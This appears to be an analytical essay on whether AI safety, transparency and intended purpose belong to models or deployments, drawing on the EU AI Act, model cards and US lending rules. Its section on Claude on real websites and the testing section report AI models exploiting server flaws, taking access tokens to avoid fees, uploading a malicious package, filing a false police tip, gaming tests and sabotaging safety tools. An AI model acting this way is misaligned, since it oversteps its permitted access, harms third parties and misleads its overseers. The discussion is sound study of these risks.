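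A law teacher who commented on the essay in the newsletter that published it, AI Snake Oil, proposed a middle position. People have misused planes and medicines too, but regulators still require them to be safe in ordinary and perhaps mildly careless use. That range of uses is a sensible choice of C, and it shows that safety claims can be useful even when misuse is possible. It works well for airliners because everybody knows what their ordinary use is. The provider of a chat assistant would have to list many ordinary uses, and a buyer whose use was not listed would learn little from the safety claim.

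### Abilities and thresholds

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or deployment. He thinks that choosing the best level for each measure takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either level do not help. The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also denied that red teaming and training models to refuse are useless. O'Keefe's reply is mainly about where to intervene. One can accept that some safeguards belong in the model and still think that "this model is safe" is an incomplete claim, because the danger depends on who uses the model and how.

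The best case for treating safety as a property of the model concerns abilities. If a model cannot design a working pathogen, it cannot do so for a student, a drug company or a terrorist. Developers use this logic when they set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they require extra safeguards however the model is used. McDermid and colleagues report that around the end of 2024, Google DeepMind's thresholds covered a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself, help people develop biological threats, automate cyberattacks, and speed up AI research.

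Testing for an ability also doesn't require considering every possible use, whereas the engineers of the electric motor had to consider every possible arrangement in a car. Testers can create the most favourable conditions they can think of, with expert prompts, good tools and further training. If the model fails even then, it should also fail for a less skilled user with fewer tools.

Formally, the claim still covers a set of contexts, but the testers use the most dangerous context to stand for the whole set. They have to find that context first, and a team that prompts the model poorly may wrongly conclude that it lacks an ability. McDermid and colleagues doubt how strong any argument from inability can be when nobody fully understands the model. New tools can also make the result obsolete after the model is released.

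Finding that a model has a dangerous capability proves less about safety than finding that it lacks one. A model that can plan a cyberattack adds little danger inside the Groningen discharge tool, where doctors have no box in which to ask for an attack. The same model adds more danger in an open chat assistant, where users can ask for one. A developer that applies its safeguards everywhere doesn't have to know every customer, but it accepts some unnecessary restrictions. For example, *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes an announcement in which Anthropic limited Claude's help with building frontier language models because recent models could speed up their own development. Such a limit also affects researchers with harmless aims.

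The EU AI Act applies similar logic to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the Commission's rule of thumb for classing a model as general-purpose. The provider must test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply regardless of which products contain the model.

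Training computation is only a rough measure of ability, however. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that policymakers had no meaningful basis for choosing a computation threshold and had picked one rather arbitrarily (10^26 in the proposals they discussed). The Act also lets the Commission consider a model's reach, including its number of business users, so even the classification of models can draw on information about use.

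Context also matters when a developer decides which abilities to set thresholds for. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring marginal risk, the additional risk compared with existing models and with tools that do not use AI. In 2024 they judged that openly released models added little risk from automated discovery of software flaws but substantial risk from sexual images made without consent. The first judgement now looks much weaker. In a threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes attackers who use AI to work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. The company tries to measure "uplift", meaning how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it. Uplift depends on the attackers' skills and the victims' defences as well as on the model, so an ability can become more or less dangerous even if the model does not change.

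### Testing before release

The usual way to assure a product is to build it, test it for its intended use, and release it only if it passes. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) argues that this approach is inadequate for advanced AI, for two reasons.

Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards. Korzekwa mentions a simulated robot that OpenAI trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. In another case, a researcher studying simulated evolution tried to remove organisms that reproduced faster than their parents by measuring each mutant in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing when they received the inputs used in the test, and to resume outside it.

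The other reason is that a capable AI system can do harm before anyone releases it. An AI model with internet access could break into other computers or manipulate people while its developers are still training or testing it, whereas a faulty brake line doesn't endanger the public until the car is on the road.

Korzekwa thinks product rules may work well as part of a larger approach. His objection is also compatible with the relational view of safety, because a laboratory is a context too, with users, surroundings and safeguards, and a developer can include it in C. But he identifies a serious gap in any scheme that starts with the intended purpose. No seller lists "being tested in our laboratory" as a use of the product, so a safety analysis of the listed uses would leave out laboratory testing.

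Models may also carry bad tendencies from one setting to another. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025. After researchers trained an experimental model on real coding exercises, it concealed its aims, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. An engineer who examined only the coding exercises would have had no obvious reason to expect these behaviours elsewhere.

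### Claude on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. The models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but the cases are useful for asking how much of the behaviour came from the models and how much from their access to the live internet.

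Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general.

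According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, and found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

The words the model submitted became a false statement to the police because the website was live, whereas on an offline copy they would have been poor test data. The testers were at fault for the gap in the instructions, but the model invented the sighting. Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That may well be right, but a cautious person with the same instructions would probably not have sent the form.

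Anthropic attributes most of the other actions to "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction when it cannot complete its task. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw and ran commands on the university's server. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

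Missing context does not explain these two cases very well. A phishing email's author can hide the dangerous link from the model, but here the models encountered the restrictions. Their similar behaviour in unrelated tasks suggests a tendency in the models themselves. The published cases don't show how common this tendency is, because they don't include a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

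A better way to separate the two causes is to change one while holding the other fixed. Anthropic did this for three of the four more serious incidents it assessed in September 2026, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it.

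The researchers first kept the model fixed and varied its situation by restarting recorded runs partway through and editing the evidence the model saw. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often after they added clues that nobody had authorised it. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

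They then kept the situation fixed and varied the model. In a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A gap that large in the same exercise is good evidence that the models differ. But the percentages may not carry over to real use, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

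Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model's usual protections against hacking were disabled. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. It had the same access in the other 34 runs but took no such actions, so access made the harm possible but not inevitable.

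Anthropic's explanations and remedies also involve both causes. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) blamed the earlier incidents on a failure of operational security and on the models' willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow task, together with motivated reasoning. The company later concluded that the four September cases would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as planned. After the October findings, it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It also said it was changing its training, but acknowledged that training alone was not yet sufficient.

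These incidents support Korzekwa's warnings fairly well, because the harm occurred in testing and internal use, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. They support Narayanan and Kapoor less directly because, although the most effective safeguard was outside the model, the danger did not come from a malicious user.

How much a buyer should care about persistence depends on what the product has to do. A discharge-summary tool doesn't need web access, so its builder can remove it and make most of this behaviour impossible. A shopping agent needs live websites, so its builder has to rely much more on the model's tendencies and on monitoring.

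### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues propose a division of labour. "Downstream safety" is the traditional engineering of a product in its context, such as the robot in the care home. "Upstream safety" is the work that model developers do on general abilities and safeguards before anyone has chosen an application. Model developers and downstream engineers have different questions to answer, but the developers' findings can help the engineers.

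In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a pump set to deliver a drug too fast. A capability threshold does not describe a hazard, because a model that can acquire computers and run more copies of itself might use them to search for signs of cancer or to make pictures of cats. McDermid and colleagues compare such abilities to what aviation engineers call "particular risks", which are single events with effects across a whole aircraft. For example, when an engine bursts, its fragments can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at the same time. Particular risks deserve attention even before anyone has worked out every way they could cause harm.

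Upstream tests could also give product engineers a list of the ways a model tends to go wrong. One well-known problem is distributional shift, in which a system meets conditions that differ from its training data. That description is too general for the designer of a driverless car, who would need to ask more specific questions. If the model learned to drive in France, the designer would ask whether German signs have the same meanings and are the same size, so that the car can detect them from the same distance. Another question is whether a move from American to British roads would cause more dangerous errors. McDermid and colleagues admit that turning general failures into specific questions is still a research problem.

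Knowledge of the model also matters when engineers add a second safeguard. A company might use one language model to do a task and another to check the result. If developers trained both on the same data or adapted them from the same model, they may make the same mistakes, and the checker would then provide less protection than an independent model would. A product team would struggle to discover this without information from the models' developers.

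The division could extend to regulators. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency can assess a tool that plans ships' voyages, but it has neither the legal powers nor the staff to deal with risks outside shipping. McDermid and colleagues suggest that a national AI regulator could handle direct uses of general-purpose models, such as attempts to influence elections, and failures that affect many industries together. For example, if all forms of transport relied on the same model for bookings, one fault could stop them all.

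This reconciliation is plausible for products that a company builds for a stated use. It is less complete for an open chat assistant, which often has no deployer to do the downstream work, so the provider has to do some of it, at least for uses it knows to be common.

### Does "safe" need a standard?

Some writers on AI safety take a stricter position than Narayanan and Kapoor, holding that "safe" has no meaning for a model until there is a standard for a particular use. Engineers can rate a metal rod to bear a certain load for a certain time within a range of temperatures, and then test whether it does. A rod that meets the standard for one machine may not meet it for another. Red teams look for known weaknesses in a language model, but they have no agreed requirement to test it against. On this view, a released model is unsafe unless its developer has stated what it is safe for, checked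 it against a relevant standard and warned people not to use it for anything else.

Critics reply that a safety standard does not change the strength of the rod. If a car builder uses the rod in a country whose standard it meets, and an identical one in a country with no standard, the two cars are equally likely to break down. The standard gives the builder a reason for confidence, and it may be foolish to use the rod without one, but a badly written standard could approve a rod that snaps.

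The critics are right that a missing standard does not make a model unsafe. If "safe" had no meaning without a standard, neither would "unsafe". A model without a standard lacks assurance, because nobody has justified confidence in it. A developer could truthfully say, "We do not know whether this model is safe for calculating doses," even if no authority had published a standard for dose calculators.

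The example is limited, however, because both rods are in the same kind of car and carry the same load. The question of whether a rod is safe has no answer without the car, although we can still report the weight at which it bends. A claim of safety needs a use and an acceptable level of risk, but not an official standard. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf's case for operating limits starts from a similar requirement, that developers state the conditions of use before they claim safety.

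### Claims that need no deployment

Several useful claims about models have a definite meaning before anyone chooses a use for them. The percentage in the third row comes from Anthropic's simulated exercise, and the other claims are illustrations.

| Claim about a model | Definite without a deployment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "It never produces sexual images of children" | Yes | The content is unacceptable in every context |
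| "It cannot complete this attack, even with these tools and a month of expert help" | Yes | The stated tools and help replace the list of possible users |
| "It was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of this exercise" | Yes | The exercise is the context |
| "It answers 98% of questions correctly" | No | The rate depends on which questions people ask |
| "Nobody can misuse it" | Yes | It covers every context, and is false for any model capable enough to be useful |
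| "It is safe" | No | It names neither a use nor an acceptable risk |

A definite claim can still be hard to establish, because even a month of expert help may be too little to reveal an ability. It can also be true but of little use to a particular buyer. A hospital may be glad that a model cannot plan a cyberattack, but it still has to find out how often the model leaves a medicine off a list.

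Developers can also limit a claim to one kind of threat. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its frontier models of summer 2025 did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report excluded cases in which people deliberately use a model to cause harm, so the argument from missing context is much weaker here. But the claim still involves some assumptions about deployment, because a model that can only draft text for a human reader has fewer ways to cause a catastrophe than one that controls a company's servers.

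## Transparency: to whom, and for what?

People use the word "transparency" for at least four things, and only some of them are facts about a model. Transparency looks easier to promise than fairness or safety because a developer can publish a model's training data and test results before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

Suppose a software firm builds a lending tool on a general-purpose language model and sells it to a bank. The model reads each applicant's payslips and bank statements and enters the figures on a form. A scorecard converts the form into points, and the bank refuses anyone with fewer than 200. The bank also runs a chat assistant on its website. The table lists the four kinds of transparency and the main EU AI Act article on each.

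| Kind of transparency | Who needs it here | AI Act | Can anyone specify it without a deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Customers who use the chat assistant | Article 50 | Mostly |
| Documenting a model | The software firm, researchers, the public | Article 53 | Yes |
| Giving a deployer what it needs to use a system properly | The bank | Article 13 | Only in outline |
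| Explaining one decision | An applicant whom the bank refuses | Article 86 | No |

### Telling people they are dealing with AI

Whether someone is talking to an AI system doesn't depend on what the system is for. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and deployers must disclose deepfakes and the use of emotion recognition.

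The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) note that Article 50 covers general-purpose systems such as chatbots but does not explicitly apply to models. The Commission still encourages model developers to build in suitable measures to make it easier for companies that use their models to comply.

Whether a system needs a notice saying that it is AI depends on its audience. A coding assistant available only to professional programmers needs no notice, since they can easily tell that it is AI, but a helpdesk chatbot for the public needs one. To use this exception, a provider must work out who is likely to encounter the system and how observant the average member of that audience is. The Commission would allow the exception only where "almost no doubt" remains. Where a notice is needed, a prominent one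 at the start is usually enough, though a system that gives financial advice will probably need reminders. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is the statement "this system uses LLMs".

A provider can meet most of these requirements without knowing its customers. For example, the provider of an AI agent may be unable to predict whether the agent will write to people. The Commission wants such an agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. This rule is definite enough that one unlabelled email to a hotel receptionist could show that the agent had broken it. Applying the rule too widely does little harm, although people who see too many notices stop paying attention to them.

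In the example, the bank's chat assistant has to identify itself as an AI system. The lending tool is used in the back office and does not interact with applicants, so this part of Article 50 does not cover it. But the Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and the European Commission notes that Article 26 requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them.

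### What developers disclose about their models

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that want to build it into their own systems enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. The documentation includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, the formats it accepts, its licence and information about its training data. The developer must also publish a summary of the training content. Nearly all of this can be specified without a particular deployment in mind, and a reader can check whether an item is missing.

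Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what developers make public. ("Foundation model" is roughly another name for a general-purpose model.) The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth a point each. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources that went into the company's main model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 what happens when people use it. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores, which rose by almost 10 points on average as a result.

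The average final score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall must come from a harder test, because 55 of the indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The project's summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), adds that only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

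Companies earned about half of the downstream points, a larger share than in the other two areas. They were much more open about their usage rules than about how people use their models. All 13 published which uses they permit and prohibit, but the average score was 25% for usage data and 29% for impact, which covers who uses a model and in which products. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its main model.

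Developers cannot fix all of this by being more open. IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, explained that they lack important information about how their customers use the models. On several indicators, the Index gives a point to a developer that admits it lacks the information and names whoever has it. That is fair to the developer, but a developer can score high while the public still knows little about how its models are used.

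### Model cards

Many developers publish a model card, a short document in a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It has sections on the model's training data, test data and results, with the results broken down by group where possible. The "intended use" section lists the uses and users the developer had in mind, as well as out-of-scope uses.

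One sample card in the 2019 paper describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its intended uses include finding the smiling pictures in a collection. Detecting emotions is out of scope because the people who labelled the training pictures judged only whether a face appeared to be smiling. A shop that hoped to measure its customers' moods could learn from one line of this card that the model was unsuitable.

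These fields are much less informative for a general-purpose model. Meta's card for Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, lists the intended uses as commercial and research use, assistant-like chat and a variety of text-generation tasks. Uses that break the law or Meta's policy are out of scope, as is use in languages the model does not support. The software firm would find nothing there about payslips. Wan and colleagues also found that companies' model cards and technical reports generally omit essential facts about the model, such as its size.

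Better cards would not necessarily solve the firm's problem, because full disclosure about a model can still leave a deployer uninformed about its own use. IBM's Granite 3.3 earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources that went into it. IBM also disclosed that a model in the Granite 3 family cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for data processing. An investor may find this valuable, but the firm still wouldn't know how often the model misreads a payslip.

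Such documents don't replace testing, but they can make it cheaper and better directed. If a bank's customers write in Finnish, the share of Finnish in the training data helps the bank decide how thoroughly to test. None of the 13 companies reported how far its test questions overlap with the training data. Without that figure, the firm can't tell how much of a high score comes from the model having seen the questions before. All 13 did publish a log of changes, which helps the firm decide when to repeat its own tests.

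Someone also has to find the documents. For the six companies that submitted no report, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for public information alongside their own experts. On average, the agent found relevant material that the experts had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and a bank's purchasing department would probably miss more than the experts did.

### Instructions for the bank

Article 13 sets a different standard from Article 53, based on what deployers have to do. The provider of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover, among other things, the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it could foreseeably cause harm and the arrangements for human oversight. They should also give its performance for particular groups of people where appropriate.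 This list applies to high-risk systems in general, but writing the instructions for the lending tool requires knowing what it does and for whom.

Suppose the tool misreads the income of 2% of employees and 10% of self-employed people, whose documents vary more. At a bank where a tenth of applicants are self-employed, it misreads the income of 2.8% of all applicants (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%). At a bank for freelancers, where four fifths of applicants are self-employed, it misreads the income of 8.4%. If the software firm reports only the 2.8% it measured at the first bank, the second bank will get three times as many errors as it expects.

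The firm can avoid this by reporting the two rates separately, so that each bank can combine them with what it knows about its own applicants. A provider can therefore write useful instructions for customers it has never met, as long as it correctly guesses which differences between them matter. But it may guess wrong. For example, if the firm tested only clean scans, neither rate will hold for a bank whose applicants send phone photos.

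### One refused loan

Nadia applies to the bank, scores 150 points and receives a refusal. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, give her a right to specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, explained the purpose of this duty in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). Lenders are less likely to discriminate when they know they must explain their decisions, and applicants who know the reasons can try to improve their credit or correct a mistake.

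Under Regulation B, the bank cannot tell Nadia only that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The bank does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant.

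The commentary allows several methods of choosing the reasons. A lender may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Nadia's invented figures show that the choice of method can matter.

| Factor | Nadia's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | 40 | 50 | 80 |
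| Payment record | 60 | 70 | 85 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 45 | 45 |
| Savings | 35 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 150 | 205 | 260 |

Nadia lost the most points on length of residence (30) when compared with people who just passed, and on existing debts (40) when compared with all applicants. Both reasons are accurate, but she might conclude from the first that she should wait and from the second that she should pay off her debts. She can't tell from either how to get the loan. Even an average score for length of residence would bring her total to only 180.

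The notice may help Nadia more if the bank has made a mistake. Suppose the language model misread an old statement and entered a loan that she has already repaid. "Existing debts" would then accurately describe what the scorecard counted. Nadia knows she has no debts, so she can object without any knowledge of the model's training data.

The bank's model checker tests the tool independently of the people who built it, and has to find out whether it works for applicants in general. Nadia's notice covers only one case, so the checker needs a large sample of documents with the figures the model took from them, the scorecard's rules, and records of which past borrowers repaid.

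The checker also has to test the explanations. With a scorecard, this is simple arithmetic. If the bank instead let the language model decide on loans and write the reasons itself, the model could give a fluent reason that had no influence on the decision. The checker could test for this by taking several hundred refused applications, improving only the factor the model gave as the reason, and counting how often the decision changes. If the count were low, the checker would have to investigate further, though the reasons could still be true, since an applicant can fall short on several factors.

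The CFPB circular warned that methods for explaining a complex model after the fact only approximate it. Lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for some models. The agency concluded that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give accurate reasons for its decisions.

According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025. Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and the regulation. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes in force since 21 July 2026, and the duty to give reasons is not among them. Lenders can no longer rely on the circular's reading of the law, but it is hard to see how a lender that doesn't know its real reasons could describe them accurately.

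A regulator has to judge the bank's conduct over thousands of decisions. Nadia's reasons cannot show whether the bank treats women and men alike, so the regulator needs records of many applicants, including those the bank accepted. The evidence it needs also depends on the law, so it can change even when the models and applicants stay the same. One of the July changes removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Under that test, a large gap in approval rates could be central to a case. Regulators who apply the new rule will need more evidence of why the lender treated people differently.

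The right explanation also depends on how the bank organises its work. If Nadia passes the scorecard and a loan officer then refuses her, the CFPB commentary requires reasons from the officer's review. If her score is borderline and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. Article 86 of the AI Act raises a similar issue in Europe, because it entitles people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions about them. The language model's developer could publish everything it knows and still be unable to give that explanation.

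### When more disclosure is worse

The bank could try to satisfy everyone by giving each of them all of its information. Nadia would then have to search thousands of pages for her reasons, and some of those pages would contain things she should not read.

Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, helps to explain the second problem. She argues that norms about information vary with the setting. To judge whether sharing information is appropriate, one has to specify whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms the sender shares it. If a patient tells a doctor in confidence about their depression, the doctor may tell a specialist, but telling the patient's bank would violate the norms of medicine.

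Nadia might best understand why the bank refused her if it showed her the file of the most similar applicant it had accepted, but that would expose a stranger's debts. A regulator may read the same file, because checking such files is its job and it has to keep them confidential. The bank could instead show Nadia a made-up applicant who would only just have been accepted.

Usage data pose the same problem on a larger scale. Publishing users' conversations would fill one of the biggest gaps the Index found, but it would also reveal what people had asked about their illnesses and marriages. The Index therefore asks for anonymised data sorted into categories of use. Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader in this area for publishing findings from a million conversations.

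Nissenbaum's theory concerns personal information, so it offers little guidance on whether a developer should publish its model's size or energy use. It can also seem to favour existing norms, including bad ones. She answers that a norm should serve the purposes and values of its setting. By that standard, Congress improved on the old norm in 1976 when it added the duty to give reasons, because applicants could then challenge mistakes and discrimination. The same argument would not justify sending the reasons given to Nadia to her employer.

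## Intended purpose: what the seller says the system is for

In product law, a product's intended purpose is what its seller says it is for. This gives regulators a context to work with before anyone has used the product, because a seller who has named a use can look up the safety rules for it.

Boine and Rolnick illustrate this with geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer has to follow one European standard if it sells the fabric for roads and another if it sells it for dams. The purpose can also determine whether a buyer got what they paid for. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony because it was two centimetres taller than advertised. Most buyers would hardly have cared, but the seller had sold this pony for competitions, and it was too tall to enter them.

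### The definition in the AI Act

Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends for a system, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The evidence for that use comes from the provider's instructions, sales and promotional materials, statements and technical documentation, so the provider is answerable for its advertisements even if its manual is cautious.

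A system's intended purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk under the Act. A system can be high-risk because it is intended for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, scoring exams or assessing creditworthiness. It is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, such as the laws on medical devices, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale.

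Boine and Rolnick point out that a high-risk system must be accurate enough for its intended purpose, and that its provider does not have to test it beyond what that purpose requires. They suggest that a system used in hiring or immigration may need to be more accurate than an app that recognises songs.

The Act distinguishes intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means a use outside the intended purpose that the provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. Suppose a company sells a system for reading mammograms from healthy women in a screening programme. A hospital might also use it on women who have already found a lump, although the company never tested it on them. The company has to consider this use when it assesses the system's risks, but it doesn't have to make the system work equally well for both groups. If its brochure recommended the system for women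 with symptoms, that use would become part of the intended purpose.

### A product sold for almost anything

This approach works well when the seller chooses a use first and then builds the product. Boine and Rolnick argued in 2023, before lawmakers had agreed on the final Act, that the high-risk duties assume this order. For example, the provider's data must suit the people it intends the system to be used on, but the provider of a chat assistant can't say who those people are. A maker of geotextiles can test its fabric for both roads and dams, but the provider of a general-purpose system would need different data and methods for each use.

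Some uses would also surprise the provider. Boine and Rolnick mention researchers who used a language model to reproduce COMPAS reoffending scores, which it was not built to do.

They overstate slightly when they call compliance impossible for such providers. A provider could choose three sensitive uses, meet the requirements for each and exclude all others. But it would then be selling three context-specific systems that share a model, and it would have given up the main attraction of a general-purpose product.

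Lawmakers tried several solutions. In November 2021, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, proposed that a general-purpose system should not count as having an intended purpose. Selling one would then carry no duties, and anyone who used it for a high-risk purpose would become its provider. In May 2022 the Council reversed its position and proposed that providers of general-purpose systems that people might use in high-risk settings should have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, unless their instructions explicitly excluded such uses. Boine and Rolnick thought providers would simply have added the exclusion to their terms of use.

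### Broad marketing and narrow disclaimers

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would close most of that loophole. Paragraph 12 covers systems with several purposes, including general-purpose ones. If a provider presents such a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat its intended purpose as including those uses, and the system would be high-risk. This applies especially where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's capabilities.

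Suppose a company advertises a chat assistant as "a colleague for every task at work". Its terms of service prohibit using the assistant to choose between job applicants, but a video on its website shows a manager pasting in ten CVs and asking for the best three. Under the draft, the prohibition would not keep the assistant out of the high-risk category, because the video promotes the use that the terms prohibit. The company would have to remove the video and describe the limit clearly and concretely in all its materials.

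Article 3(12) mentions instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation as relevant documents, and paragraph 12 of the draft adds contracts, terms of service and usage policies. This can help a careful provider, because its usage policy then counts as evidence of what the system is for, but it also makes contradictions easier to find. The law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reads paragraph 12 as a warning to sellers of "enterprise copilots", the general assistants that companies buy for their staff. On this reading, an exclusion in the contract has to be reflected to some degree in how the product operates.

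One could reasonably object that paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft merges intended purpose with foreseeable use, and a court might agree. The Act defines intended purpose by the specific context that the provider has described, and a provider that advertises help with "every task" has described no specific context. The Commission relies partly on whether hiring was foreseeable to infer that the provider intended the system for hiring, but the Act already has a separate category for foreseeable uses that the provider did not intend.

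The Commission's best reply is that "every task" includes hiring. A company that profits from making a broad claim has little reason to object when a regulator takes it literally. This reply is convincing against the company with the video, but weaker against a provider that offers a plain chat window, makes few claims and doesn't mention hiring.

Even if the Commission is right about the law, the provider of a chat assistant can't tell from a "high-risk" label which applicants to test it on. In practice, paragraph 12 may therefore lead providers to exclude high-risk uses more carefully and run fewer advertisements that contradict those exclusions. That would still help buyers, who could at least trust the exclusions.

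### When a customer becomes the provider

The opposite view, on which the Council's 2021 proposal was based, is that the user determines the purpose. This makes a good deal of sense because the user often knows more about the use than the provider does. An employer that ranks applicants with a chat assistant knows the vacancy, the applicants and what happens to those ranked lowest, while the assistant's provider may not know that the employer exists.

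The final Act adopts part of this view in Article 25. According to the European Commission's summary, a deployer or other third party takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The third condition explicitly covers general-purpose systems.

An employer might change the system's purpose without noticing, because a standing instruction to score CVs could be enough, even without retraining a model or writing any code. The employer would then have to produce the technical documentation, manage the risks and show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

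Boine and Rolnick doubted that many users could do this. They noted that users of high-risk systems are often local public bodies, such as schools and emergency services, with little money or expertise. Such a body would need to know whether the training data represented its population, and would usually have to train the model further. They expected some users to ignore the rules and others to avoid high-risk uses.

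Amendments adopted in July 2026 offer these new providers some help. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the original provider stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate with the new provider. Where relevant, it must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. Breaking this duty can now lead to a fine. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

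The table combines these rules with paragraph 12 of the draft. In every case, an employer uses the product to rank job applicants.

| How the provider describes its product | Who has the provider's duties? | Must the original provider help the employer take them on? |
|---|---|---|
| "A colleague for every task at work", with no consistent limits | The original provider | The question does not arise |
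| The same slogan and a hiring video, but terms that prohibit hiring | The original provider | The question does not arise |
| A general assistant, with hiring and other high-risk uses excluded in all materials | The employer | No |
| A tool for sorting customers' emails, with no mention of hiring | The employer | Yes |

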